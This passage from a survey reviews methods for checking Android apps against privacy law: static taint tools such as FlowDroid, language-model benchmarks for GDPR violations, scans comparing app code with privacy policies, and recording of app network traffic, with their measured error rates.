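| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 158 hand-made apps | 88% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 25 apps from Google Play | 90% | 23% |

Precision held up throughout, though the last figure is based on only 21 reports. The other tools were not fit for comparison. Amandroid reported 0, 3, 20, 28 and 43 leaks in separate runs on the same app, so the researchers stopped using it. DroidSafe's developers warn against using it on large apps.

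TaintBench, which Linghui Luo and colleagues published in 2021, consists of 39 real malicious apps with documented leaks. FlowDroid and Amandroid again did worse on these than on hand-made apps, and the newer version of each tool was less accurate than the older one.

### Blind spots

Crashes account for less than a third of the 63 leaks that FlowDroid missed in the Google Play test. In the apps that it did finish, the most common cause was missing summaries, which led to 22 of the misses. FlowDroid doesn't read all of Android's own code but relies on summaries of what each Android command does with its inputs, and it often lost track of data where a summary was missing. For example, one app put a password into a web request with a command called "setEntity", and FlowDroid had no rule that the request now contained the password. Another 16 misses came from data that an app saved in Android's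 settings store and read back later.

Four other blind spots are harder to close because the relevant code is hidden from the tool or missing from the app. The table gives the F-measures Pauck and colleagues obtained on the corresponding parts of DroidBench.

| Blind spot | FlowDroid | Best of the six tools |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between apps | 0% | 63% (DIALDroid) |
| Code loaded at run time | 0% | 50% (Amandroid) |
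| Reflection | 10% | 33% (DroidSafe) |
| Native code | 0% | 33% (Amandroid) |

Reflection means that a program calls a command by looking up its name while running. These two lines can read the phone's identification number, although the command that does so, "getDeviceId", appears nowhere in them:

```
String command = settings.getProperty("command");
Object id = manager.getClass().getMethod(command).invoke(manager);
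```

Developers often use reflection for innocent reasons, such as keeping an app compatible with old phones. FlowDroid can follow a reflective call only if the name is fixed text in the code, and even then Zhang and colleagues found that it failed to recognise a source called this way. It missed 19 of the 30 leaks in their reflection tests. Adding DroidRA, which replaces reflective calls with ordinary ones where it can, made no difference. Its makers had reported that it raised FlowDroid's recall from 8% to 92% on 13 test apps, but Zhang and colleagues used a newer FlowDroid that already handled the simple cases.

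Native code is the part of an app written in C or C++ rather than Java or Kotlin. FlowDroid treats it as a black box and, for most native functions, assumes that tainted input produces tainted output. This assumption is sensible, but if a C function fetches the device number itself and returns it, FlowDroid does not track the number because no tainted data went into the function.

An app can also download and run more code after installation, and a static tool can't analyse that code without having the file. For example, a weather app could pass a reviewer's check and, a week later, fetch a module that reads the contact list.

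Apps that communicate can split a leak between them, so that each looks harmless on its own. Arzt and colleagues found that Samsung's Push Service broadcast the phone's identification number to any app that subscribed. A subscriber could then send the number over the internet without requesting it from Android. FlowDroid partly covers such cases by treating messages to other apps as sinks, but it then reports a leak whatever the receiving app does with the data. A tool has to analyse both apps together to find the whole leak.

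Tool settings can matter as much as any of these. FlowDroid has 44 of them and DroidSafe 57. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single default option cut FlowDroid's F-measure on DroidBench from 79% to 33%. The option filters reports about messages between an app's own components. FlowDroid's developers advised switching it off and later removed it. Published F-measures for FlowDroid on DroidBench 3.0 also differ widely. One of its developers reported 87%, Zhang and colleagues 79%, and Pauck and colleagues, who left every tool on its defaults because most developers would, about 60%. Differences in settings, versions and test apps probably explain the gaps. An inspector who receives a clean report from a provider should therefore ask for the tool's version, its settings and its list of sources and sinks, which Luo and colleagues found had a large effect on accuracy by itself.

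The answer keys have faults as well. Pauck and colleagues found a DroidBench app whose documentation counts one leak although the app has none.

### Rules and language models compared

FlowDroid reports where data go, but it can't report whether the law allows it. Two benchmarks from 2025 test the legal step directly. For Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, the question was which article of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a piece of source code breaches. Their annotators marked 1,951 violations in 15 open-source projects. The researchers then compared eight language models with three other methods:

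- Formal-AST, a rule-based tool of their own, has more than 35 rules, such as "if the code collects a device number and does not check for consent, report Article 6".
- An agent built on the model GPT-4o can look up articles, search the code and run simple checks before it answers.
- A retrieval method gives a model similar examples from a reference library.

FlowDroid could not be included because it works on compiled apps. The table shows how often each method's first answer was an article that the code breached, when the method analyzed a whole file, a module (such as one class) or only the marked lines.

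| Method | File | Module | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal-AST (rules) | 9.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 17.4% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 9.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7% | 3.0% | 61.6% |

The rules beat seven of the eight plain language models on whole files and all eight on modules. They almost always failed on single lines, because a rule about a missing consent check depends on the surrounding code. The models did far better on single lines, but part of their score may come from guessing. The violations come from 887 separate snippets, and 442 of them concern Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for using personal data. A program that always answered "Article 6" could therefore be right on up to half of the snippets. When the methods had to name every article that a snippet breached, the best F-measure, averaged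 over all articles, was under 6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the rules scored about 1%.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. More than half of the violations come from one piece of spyware, so ordinary apps account for a small share. The reference library for the retrieval method contained the test cases, although this didn't help much, since the method scored 56.9% on single lines and GPT-4o alone scored 57.5%. Some labels are also doubtful. One example in the paper marks a line that opens the camera as a breach of Article 32, on security, because the code doesn't document the processing, but the duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30.

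The benchmark also contains no code that complies with the law, so it can show whether a method picks the right article for a known violation, but not how often the method would wrongly flag compliant code.

The same three researchers also built CompliBench, which covers the data protection laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025), they tested six language models on it but no rule-based tool. The models had to find the relevant files, modules and lines, and then name the articles. The overall score penalises models that do well at one level or under one law but badly elsewhere. The abstract gives the top score as 0.33, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the introduction highlights the overall stability of GPT-4o, which scored 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.05. Finding the code was a significant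 bottleneck, whereas in the GDPR benchmark the methods had more trouble naming every article that a snippet breached.

The models in both benchmarks are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher, but that would not correct the labels or supply the missing compliant code.

### How precision falls when breaches are rare

The lack of compliant code matters because a scan's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises. Precision is a function of the recall r, the false-positive rate f (the share of compliant programs the tool wrongly reports) and the base rate b (the share of all programs in breach).

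precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 programs with a tool that has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Half of the programs might be in breach if they came from a test set, while 5% could be closer to the share in a whole app store.

| | 50% in breach | 5% in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in breach | 500 | 50 |
| Breaches that the tool reports | 400 | 40 |
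| Compliant programs that it wrongly reports | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 400 of 450, or 89% | 40 of 135, or 30% |

In the second case, seven out of ten reports are wrong. To restore 89% precision, the tool's makers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

In *Toward LLM-Driven GDPR Compliance Checking for Android Apps* (2025), Alecci, Sannier and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether each method in a demonstration app let users delete their accounts, which is one way to honour the GDPR's right to erasure. Only 2 of the app's 1,388 methods did. The model found both but wrongly flagged three others, one of which only logged the user out. Because so few methods qualified, its precision was only 40% despite a false-positive rate of 0.21%.

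For this purpose 40% was good enough, since a reviewer had to read five methods rather than 1,388, but it would be a poor basis for issuing fines.

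## Static scans of published apps against their privacy policies

Comparing an app with its privacy policy means examining the code and reading the policy. Researchers have automated both since 2016, and by 2018 they were scanning a million apps at a time. The scans flag potential inconsistencies in most apps that have a policy, but when the researchers checked samples by hand, more than half of the flags for some types of data were wrong. Regulators who tried the scans found them useful for choosing which apps to examine.

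### The three steps

Take a free weather app that contains an advertising company's library, which is ready-made code that the developer added to earn money from ads. A scan of this app has three steps:

1. Classify the policy text. A program notes, for each practice on a list (such as sharing location with other companies), whether the policy discloses it.
2. Find the practices in the code. A static tool searches for the Android commands that return the phone's location, and works out whether the developer's own code or the advertiser's library calls them.
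3. Compare the two. If the app shares location and the policy doesn't disclose it, the scan reports a potential inconsistency. If the policy discloses more than the app does, the scan reports nothing.

In *Toward a Framework for Detecting Privacy Policy Violations in Android Application Code*, Slavin, Wang and colleagues (2016) mapped 76 policy phrases to Android commands. They then used FlowDroid to trace data through 477 popular apps and reported 341 potential violations. FlowDroid failed on 102 of the apps, even with half an hour for each. The method also ignored denials such as "we do not collect your location", and it didn't distinguish the developer from other companies that receive data, although the law often does.

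In 2017, Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues scanned 17,991 free apps for *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*. They could scan that many only because they did not trace data through each app's code. Their tool looks for commands such as "getDeviceId", then checks whether the call comes from one of ten popular advertising and analytics libraries and whether the app has the permission the command needs. A library does much the same thing in every app, so the team built sample apps with the ten libraries, recorded what they sent, and applied the results to all other apps. The analysis took 6.2 seconds per app and failed on 0.4% of them.

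This shortcut makes the tool miss sharing through any other library. The tool also misses personal data that users type in, because no Android command on the list returns that data. It shares the main blind spots of taint tools, such as native code and reflection. A later method for typed-in data found 39 potential violations in 120 finance, health and dating apps, according to the research portal CPS-VO.

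### Where the right answers came from

To measure errors, Zimmeck and colleagues needed correct answers for both the policies and the apps. For the policies, they used 115 that ten law students had annotated. Three students read each policy, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The team developed its classifiers on 75 of the policies and tested them on the other 40.

To test the code analysis, they chose 40 apps from the publishers of the test policies. They determined what these apps did by decrypting the data they sent, reading their code by hand and studying the libraries' documentation. Measured against these findings, the code analysis had a mean F-measure of 96% over six practices: collecting and sharing device identifiers, location and contact details.

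That average is very good, but it comes from only 40 apps. The perfect score for sharing contact details is based on the one app that shared them. For collecting location, one of the more common practices, precision was only 73%.

The team assumed that if a policy doesn't mention a practice, the practice does not occur. An app that collects location data under a policy that doesn't mention it therefore counts as inconsistent, just as if the policy had denied the collection. They made this assumption because they interpret enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as not allowing policies to leave practices out.

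In the best-known FTC case they cite, Snapchat's policy flatly denied a practice, stating "We do not ask for, track, or access any location-specific information", while its Android app sent location data to analytics companies. Denials are uncommon in app policies, so most reports in these scans probably concern silence. *Mobile App Privacy Compliance* (2017), a shorter account of the same project, acknowledges that the results depend strongly on this reading of the law. The rule is easy to adapt for other countries, but doing so would change the number of inconsistencies.

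### What the scans reported

Of the 17,991 apps, 9,295 linked to a policy from their Play Store page. After allowing for broken links, Zimmeck and colleagues compared 9,050 apps with their policies and found a mean of 1.83 potential inconsistencies per app. No potential inconsistencies were found in 1,461 apps. The most common potential inconsistencies were undisclosed sharing of device identifiers (63% of apps), undisclosed collection of device identifiers (50%) and undisclosed collection of location (41%).

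The test on 40 pairs of apps and policies gives an idea of how far to trust these percentages. The scan made 240 checks, six for each pair, and reported 42 potential inconsistencies. Of these, 32 were real, and it missed 5 others, so precision was 76% and recall 86%. But the errors were uneven:

| Undisclosed practice | Reported | Of which real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting device identifiers | 8 | 6 | 0 |
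| Collecting location | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Sharing device identifiers | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Sharing location | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sharing contact details | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the same precision held for all 9,050 apps, about 22% rather than 41% would collect location without disclosing it. The 63% for sharing device identifiers is more likely to be too low. Zimmeck and colleagues attribute both problems to their list of Android commands, which included some that apps only occasionally use to collect location and left out some that are relevant to sharing identifiers. So even for Android it is hard to get the list right.

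In *MAPS*, Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 1,035,853 free apps, nearly all that they could download from the Play store in April and May 2018. They trained the policy classifiers on app policies that a privacy lawyer had annotated. They still searched the code only for commands, because a fifth of Slavin's FlowDroid runs had failed and that failure rate was too high for a store-wide scan.

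| | Slavin, 2016 | Zimmeck, 2017 | MAPS, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 477 | 17,991 | 1,035,853 |
| Code analysis | Follows the data | Looks up commands | Looks up commands |
| Potential inconsistencies per app | 0.71 | 1.83 (apps with a policy) | 2.89 (all apps) |

The rising numbers in the last row don't show that apps got worse. MAPS checked 27 practices instead of six and included apps that had no policy. It also counted an app if its code called a command for reading personal data, whether or not the data left the phone.

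Of the million apps, 49.1% had no link to a policy, although 88.6% of all apps performed at least one of the practices. Of the apps with links, 31% had no policy the program could analyse, often because the page was missing or not in English. Third-party code caused more potential inconsistencies than the developers' own, possibly because developers didn't know what the libraries they had added did. One developer of apps for conferences and trade groups had 146 apps that seemed to read cell-tower location without disclosing it.

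To test MAPS, the researchers ran 100 apps by hand on a phone that recorded which commands they called, but 17 couldn't be analysed. For undisclosed access by other companies' code, precision ranged from 96% for device identifiers to 29% for phone numbers, where the scan was right in two of seven cases. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers counted any practice they did not see during the run as absent. They estimated how the error rates affected the totals and found no evidence that the scan had overcounted on average.

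### Errors in reading the policy

Wrong reports can come from misreading the policy as well as from faulty code analysis. If the scan misses the sentence in which a policy discloses location sharing, it will report that sharing as undisclosed, however well it has analysed the code.

Even people disagree about what policies disclose. Three law students read each policy for the 2017 study, and they agreed on whether it disclosed the collection of contact details for only 86 of 115 policies. Researchers often measure such agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and they consider values below 0.67 doubtful. Six of the study's eight policy questions scored below 0.67. The mean for the MAPS policies was 0.78, perhaps because the annotators had more uniform training.

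The 2017 classifiers were right about 75% to 93% of the test policies, depending on the question. They were weakest at recognising disclosures of sharing, which few policies contained, and missing these disclosures produces false alarms.

A policy can also contradict itself, in which case the scan's result depends on which sentence the program picks up. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) is designed to find such contradictions. It extracts from each sentence who collects or shares which data, and whether the sentence affirms or denies this. A hierarchy of terms lets it match "we do not collect personal information" with a later sentence about collecting e-mail addresses. PolicyLint reported contradictions in 14.2% of the policies of 11,430 apps. The team checked 510 contradictions by hand and found some worrying patterns, such as policies that redefine common terms.

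Two later teams tested PolicyLint and found it much less reliable. For *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps* (Bui, Yao and colleagues, 2021), two annotators spent a total of 108 hours reading 108 policies and found 189 contradictory pairs of sentences. PolicyLint found only 10% of these, and only 19% of the pairs it reported were real contradictions, largely because it ignores the purpose of data use. It treats "we do not share your personal data for marketing" as "we do not share your personal data", which then contradicts any sentence that says the app shares personal data.

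Bui and colleagues' own tool, PurPliance, also extracts the purpose of each practice. On the same policies it reached 95% precision and 50% recall. Without the purpose analysis, its precision would have been 60%. Most of the contradictions it missed involved complicated sentences, references across sentences such as "this information", or data types missing from its hierarchy. It flagged contradictions in 18% of the 16,802 policies it scanned.

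*PoliGraph* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2023) represents a whole privacy policy as a graph. Policies often list the data collected in one section and who receives "personal information" in another, and a tool that reads one sentence at a time can't combine the two. If one sentence lists location as personal information and another lists travel partners as recipients of personal information, the graph links travel partners to location.

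| Test | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory sentence pairs (Bui and colleagues) | PolicyLint | 19% | 10% |
| | PurPliance | 95% | 50% |
| Statements about collecting data (Cui and colleagues) | PolicyLint | 92% | 30% |
| | PoliGraph | 97% | 71% |

When a policy is compared with an app's code, the policy's statements about collecting data matter more than its contradictions, because a missed statement can make a disclosed practice look like a potential inconsistency. PolicyLint missed 70% of these statements, and PoliGraph missed 29%. Cui and colleagues also rechecked apps that PoliCheck, a tool based on PolicyLint, had compared with recorded network traffic. They found more clear disclosures than PoliCheck had for every type of data, and 72 of the 85 apps that sent phone numbers had clearly disclosed doing so.

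Contradictions remained difficult to detect accurately. Of 86 contradictions that PolicyLint reported, Cui and colleagues judged 79 to be false alarms. Their own tool narrowed PolicyLint's findings across the whole collection to 211 pairs of statements, of which only 53 were real contradictions. A typical false alarm paired "we do not collect personal data when you visit the site" with a sentence about collecting it when users sign up.

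The true share is hard to infer from the 14.2% figure. Most of PolicyLint's individual findings were probably wrong, which suggests that the share is lower. But Bui and colleagues' annotators found at least one contradiction in 47 of their 108 policies (44%), which suggests that it is higher. The teams may have defined contradictions differently. As with FlowDroid, the best scores come from the tools' own developers. Outsiders measured the error rate of only one of the three tools here, PolicyLint, and found it far higher than its developers had.

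Cui and colleagues expected language models to replace much of this machinery, with graphs still useful for organising the models' answers. The system that Zhao and colleagues tried on TikTok's and Meta's policies in 2025 works roughly this way, but its accuracy can't be compared with the figures in the table. Current models would probably have little trouble interpreting the sentence about marketing or the phrase "this information". But a better model won't help much where a policy is so vague that three law students can't agree on what it means.

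### How errors in code and text compound

A scan's report is correct only if the program classifies both the code and the policy correctly, or makes two errors that cancel out. Suppose a scan covers 10,000 apps, of which 4,000 send the user's location to an advertiser, and 60% of policies disclose this kind of sharing, whether or not the app does it. The code analysis and the policy classifier are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

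| App sends location | Policy discloses it | Apps | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1,600 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 1,296 |
| Yes | Yes | 2,400 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 216 |
| No | No | 2,400 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 216 |
| No | Yes | 3,600 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 36 |

Only the 1,600 apps in the top row are really inconsistent. The scan finds 1,296 of them, a recall of 81%. It makes 1,764 reports in all, so its precision is 73%. So even though the two tools are each right nine times out of ten, more than a quarter of the scan's reports are wrong.

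The scan's precision falls if app makers improve their policies. If 90% of policies disclosed the sharing, only 400 apps would be inconsistent, and the scan would find 324 of them. But it would also wrongly report 324 apps whose disclosure it had overlooked and 108 that don't send location at all, so its precision would be 43%.

Real errors do not always reduce accuracy this much. In the 2017 test, the policy classifier was right about location collection for 88% of policies and the code analysis for 80% of apps. Multiplying the two gives 70%, but Zimmeck and colleagues found that the comparison was right for 83% of the pairs. If an app never accesses the user's location, misreading that part of the policy doesn't affect the result. However, the 83% includes all the pairs with nothing to report, and only 54% of the reports were correct.

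The MAPS test shows the compounding more directly. The code analysis flagged 17 of the test apps as containing other companies' code that read the user's e-mail address, and 8 of these reports were correct (47%). After the comparison with the policies, 13 reports remained, of which 5 were correct (38%).

An inspector who checks face-recognition logs against Article 12(3) of the AI Act would avoid most of the text error, because the same four items apply to every system and lawyers have to interpret them only once. The text error returns if the inspector checks a system against what its provider has written about it, such as the instructions for use.

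### Why a potential inconsistency is not a breach

Zimmeck and colleagues caution that an app may not be breaking the law even when a scan correctly finds that it collects something its policy doesn't mention. The legal requirement may not apply to that app, or the researchers may have misinterpreted the law. They treated advertising identifiers as personal data, for example, and assumed that no user had opted out of targeted ads. They also assumed that California's and Delaware's privacy laws cover every app in the US store, because hardly any developer would exclude those states. These assumptions are sensible, but a company's lawyer could contest each of them.

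A scan may also miss a policy posted somewhere it didn't check. The 2017 team took 40 apps that processed personal data but had no policy link in the Play store, and found policies elsewhere for 7 of them. After adjusting their estimate for this, they concluded that 71% of the apps without a link were potentially breaking the rule requiring a policy.

Laws also differ in how much evidence they require. COPPA, the US children's privacy law, requires evidence that data left the phone, whereas MAPS detects only that the code reads the data. A similar gap exists for the AI Act's logging duty, which covers only "relevant" events.

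### Trials with regulators

The 2017 team adapted its system for the office of the California Attorney General, which enforces the state's law requiring online services to post a privacy policy. The office's lawyers could enter an app or a batch of apps on a web page and see flags for potential inconsistencies.

They soon wanted more detail. The first version reported that an app shared contact details and device identifiers, but not with whom, so the researchers added the names of the recipients. In California, sharing contact details makes a stronger case, because an e-mail address is personal information by itself, while some other kinds of data count only in combination. The researchers also added a check for Facebook's login function, which gives an app the user's name, and a search for policies linked from inside the app.

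Zimmeck and colleagues tested the scan on 20 popular apps, checking its results against the lawyers' own reading of the policies. The scan flagged 8 apps for undisclosed collection of location, and 3 of those flags were correct. For undisclosed sharing of device identifiers, 15 of 16 flags were correct. The scan missed almost no real cases. The lawyers could therefore spend less time on apps without flags and concentrate on the rest, knowing that some flags would be false alarms. The results also showed them which categories of app to focus on and drew their attention to policies with vague wording. They told the researchers that the system could make them significantly more productive, but the paper gives no figures for the time saved.

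The MAPS team later worked with FTC staff to look for potential breaches of COPPA. The team filtered the scan's results down to nine popular apps from a Google programme for children's apps, whose developers had assured Google that they complied with the law. The code analysis had reported 60 practices in these apps. The team confirmed 47 by hand, found 10 to be false alarms and could not settle 3. Legal experts read the nine policies and agreed with the program's interpretation of them.

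One of the nine policies was a single line stating that the app did not collect or disclose any personal information. Other companies' code inside the app read cookies, device identifiers and the name of the user's mobile carrier. Even this would not have been enough to show a breach of COPPA, because nobody had yet run the app to see whether the data left the phone.

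## Running apps and recording what they send

To find out whether personal data leave a phone, someone has to run the app and record what it sends. Researchers have done this with Android apps since 2010, and their reports of what an app sent are nearly always correct. But a test run uses only part of an app. In the best comparison available, automated runs missed about a third of the transmissions that a human tester triggered.

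### Following data inside the phone

TaintDroid (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) is a modified version of Android that does taint analysis while apps run. It labels data from sources such as the GPS receiver or the address book, and the label follows the data through the app's variables, into files and into messages to other apps. When labelled data reach the network, it records the type of data, the app and the destination. Unlike FlowDroid, it follows only the path the app actually takes.

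In the first test, in 2010, the team picked 30 apps at random from 358 popular free ones that could use the internet and the phone's location, camera or microphone. They used every app by hand for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections, 37 of which were clearly legitimate, such as fetching a map of the user's surroundings. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics companies without asking, and 20 of the 30 used personal data suspiciously.

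The team found no false alarms when they compared the flags with the recorded traffic, but they had switched off one source, the SIM card's subscriber number. Android uses that number's first digits, which identify the country and network, in many settings, so the label spread to unrelated data.

In 2012 the team tried to repeat the test, but ten of the apps had disappeared from the store and two crashed. Seven apps had originally sent the phone's device number without telling the user. Three of them still did, and five others now did. None of the apps had dropped the permission needed to read that number, so some may just not have sent it during the test. The Coupons App, one of the worst offenders in 2010, sent nothing suspicious this time. But the phone's error log contained a web address that included the phone number, location and an e-mail address, so the app may have tried to send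 them and failed.

### Intercepting the traffic

Most later studies don't label data inside the phone. They record everything an app sends and search it for values they already know. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested thousands of children's apps in this way:

1. A modified version of Android logs every time the app reads protected data, such as the location.
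2. The Monkey, a program that Google supplies to developers, taps and swipes at random for ten minutes.
3. All traffic passes through an interceptor on the phone. Apps usually encrypt their traffic, so the researchers install a certificate that makes the phone trust the interceptor. It decrypts each message, records it and passes it on.
4. A program searches the recorded traffic for the test phone's own device number, phone number, location and so on.

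With eight phones, the team could test about 1,000 apps a day.

Apps often encode what they send, which makes the search harder. In Base64, a common encoding, the device number 4711 becomes "NDcxMQ==", so the program has to search for that too. It also searches for hashes, which are scrambled versions that can't be directly reversed but still identify the phone, because the same number always gives the same hash. Some advertising and analytics companies use their own methods. ironSource encrypted some data with a key hidden in its library, and comScore added a secret code to the phone's serial number before hashing it. Reyes and colleagues had to work out each of these by hand, and any encoding they didn't recognise would have looked like meaningless data.

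Researchers ran 5,855 free apps from Google's programme for children's apps. Of these, 73% sent sensitive data, mostly identifiers, over the internet. Only 184 apps sent location obtained through Android's location commands, and 107 sent the owner's e-mail address. Google introduced a resettable advertising identifier to limit tracking, but 66% of the 3,454 apps that shared it also sent an identifier that users can't easily reset.

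COPPA requires verifiable parental consent for many of these practices, for example through a payment or a signed form. Reyes and colleagues argue that none of the apps had obtained it, because the Monkey only tapped at random and a child could do the same. This method tests a consent rule without finding the code that implements it. It does not prove that every such app broke the law, because COPPA lets services collect identifiers without consent for some internal purposes.

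### Comparing the traffic with policies

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) compared recorded traffic with privacy policies on a large scale. Their tool, PoliCheck, combines PolicyLint's analysis of the policies with recordings made in much the same way as those of Reyes and colleagues. Andow and colleagues chose to run the apps partly because some advertising libraries let the developer decide on a server which data to collect, so two apps can have identical code although only one sends the user's location.

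A recording also shows where the data went. One popular game's policy disclosed that the developer collected device identifiers, but the app also sent them to the advertising companies Tapjoy and Flurry. A tool that ignored the recipient would have missed this. According to Andow and colleagues, such tools, including the one Slavin built in 2016, could wrongly accept transmissions in 38.4% of the apps.

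The study covered 45,603 data flows from 13,796 apps, where a flow is one type of data going to one recipient. PoliCheck sorted them by how the policy treated them:

| Treatment in the policy | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: names the data and the recipient | 223 | 0.5% |
| Vague: covers the flow only in broad terms, such as "third parties" | 25,578 | 56.1% |
| Omitted: doesn't cover the flow | 14,409 | 31.6% |
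| Incorrect: denies the flow | 1,930 | 4.2% |
| Ambiguous: both discloses and denies the flow | 3,463 | 7.6% |

The paper contains two different sets of totals, and these are the ones that add up to 45,603. Up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. Furby BOOM!, a children's game with over 10 million downloads, had an incorrect one. Its policy stated that the device ID would not be sent to anyone, but the app sent it to Unity, the company whose software was used to build the game.

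To check the results, the researchers read the policies for 180 flows. They could not decide 27 of these, and PoliCheck had classified 139 of the other 153 correctly, a precision of 90.8%. That average includes flows PoliCheck had labeled consistent. It was right about 35 of the 38 flows it had labeled incorrect disclosures, but only 18 of the 25 it had labeled omitted disclosures (72%). Most of the errors on omitted disclosures occurred because it had missed the relevant passage in the policy.

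The 42.4% comes mostly from omitted disclosures, since only 719 apps (5.2%) had an incorrect disclosure. If the two precision figures held for whole apps, the true share would be about 32%. It could be lower, because the 27 undecided flows seem to have been flagged as omitted disclosures. If all 27 were false alarms, precision for omitted disclosures would be 35%.

### Data sent before the user agrees

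Under EU law, an app often has to obtain consent before it shares data with tracking companies. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Fait Accompli?* that static analysis has difficulty checking this order, because every developer programs the consent screen differently. A tester who records traffic can leave the consent screen untouched and see what the app sends without consent. The researchers examined 1,297 apps chosen at random from the Play store and found that most engaged in tracking, but fewer than 3.5% let users refuse it.

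Also in 2021, Trung Tin Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea to 86,163 Android apps and found that 24,838 (29%) sent personal data to other companies without prior consent. *mopri* (Ziepel, Escher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nguyen's team recognised identifiers it hadn't listed in advance. The team installed the same app several times and compared the traffic, looking for long, random-looking values that behaved like identifiers.

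### Data that apps had no permission to read

An Android app needs the user's permission to read the phone's location and certain identifiers. If an app without the location permission sends the phone's location, something is wrong regardless of its privacy policy. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) used this rule as their specification in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*. It is a good specification because a program can check it without interpreting legal text.

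The researchers ran more than 88,000 apps and checked their traffic for data that the sending app should not have been able to obtain. The traffic did not show how an app had got the data, so they reverse-engineered the code responsible and then searched the code of all the apps for the same method.

| Way around the permission | Apps seen using it | Apps found with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the operating system directly for the phone's network hardware address (Unity) | 42 | 12,408 |
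| Saving the device number on the memory card, where other apps can read it (Baidu and Salmonads) | 13 | 159 |
| Reading the Wi-Fi router's address from a system table, which can reveal the phone's location | 5 | 5 |

Another app worked out where the user had been from location data stored in photos.

Static analysis alone would probably not have found these tricks, because they avoid the usual Android commands that tools look for. Once the researchers knew what to look for, the code search found the Unity code in 12,408 apps, but they had caught only 42 apps using it. The true number of apps that use it presumably lies between those two figures, because code may be present but never run, or may run only under conditions that the test didn't create.

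Reardon and colleagues describe static analysis as giving an upper bound on an app's behaviour and dynamic analysis as giving a lower bound. The lower bound holds as long as the researchers attribute the traffic to the right app. The upper bound would hold only for a sound analysis, which FlowDroid and similar tools don't provide.

### What a test run leaves out

Random input doesn't reach every screen. In December 2016, Reyes and colleagues gave a human tester and the Monkey ten minutes each with 401 apps:

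| | Screens missed | Data flows missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester, out of those the Monkey found | 9% | 20% |
| Monkey, out of those the human found | 39% | 34% |

None of these studies reports path coverage. Neither the human nor the Monkey necessarily found every flow, but the figures allow a rough estimate of the share each found. If the two had found flows independently, the Monkey's recall would be about 66% and the human's about 80%. Both estimates are probably too high, because some flows are hard for anyone to trigger in ten minutes. The Monkey was still a reasonable choice. When Shauvik Roy Choudhary and colleagues compared it with more elaborate tools on 68 open-source apps in 2015, it covered the most code on average.

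Login screens are a particular problem for automated input because random taps are very unlikely to create an account and confirm it by e-mail. Most large studies therefore miss whatever a banking or dating app sends after login. A human tester can log in, but needs an account, which for some apps requires being a customer.

Some apps accept only their own server's certificate, a precaution called certificate pinning, and refuse to connect through the interceptor. Ziepel and colleagues describe several ways around this. A tester can alter the app before installing it, which may make it unstable, or use a tool that switches off the check while the app runs. A tester can also record the encrypted traffic and extract the keys from the phone's memory. All of these work best with common encryption libraries, and an app with its own method may need a custom solution.

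Ziepel and colleagues built a tool, mopri, to make such tests easier for data protection authorities and ordinary users. It lists an app's permissions and tracking libraries, then records the traffic while the user operates the app. Its report shows a video of the screen next to the list of transmissions, so an inspector can see what the user was doing when the app sent something. Mopri offers both interception and key extraction, and in trials interception sometimes succeeded where extracting the keys had failed. They have not yet tested the prototype systematically, so there are no error rates. Keeping it working will also take effort, since two of the earlier tools they reviewed are no longer maintained.

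No test on the phone can detect what happens to data after they reach a server. If an app sends the user's location to its developer, and the developer's server passes it on to an advertiser, the recording shows only the first transfer. In the PoliCheck study, 622 apps sent nothing to other companies, but the privacy policies of 249 of them allowed such sharing. Some of those developers may share data from their servers, and others may have copied a standard policy.

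Some programs also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Spanish apps and store labels

The most recent large test, from Spain, is *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* by Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026). They tried to run 3,291 apps from the Spanish Play store and succeeded with 2,611. Each run lasted five minutes, two without input and three with the Monkey. The researchers granted every permission in advance and switched off certificate pinning where they could. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify which categories of data each privacy policy disclosed.

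Of 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 491 (22.5%) sent data that the policy didn't cover. The share was 49.5% among apps from public institutions and 15.1% among popular commercial apps. Almost all the public institutions' policies were in Spanish. PoliCheck and MAPS analyzed only English policies, and a scan with that limit would have missed 310 of the 491 apps.

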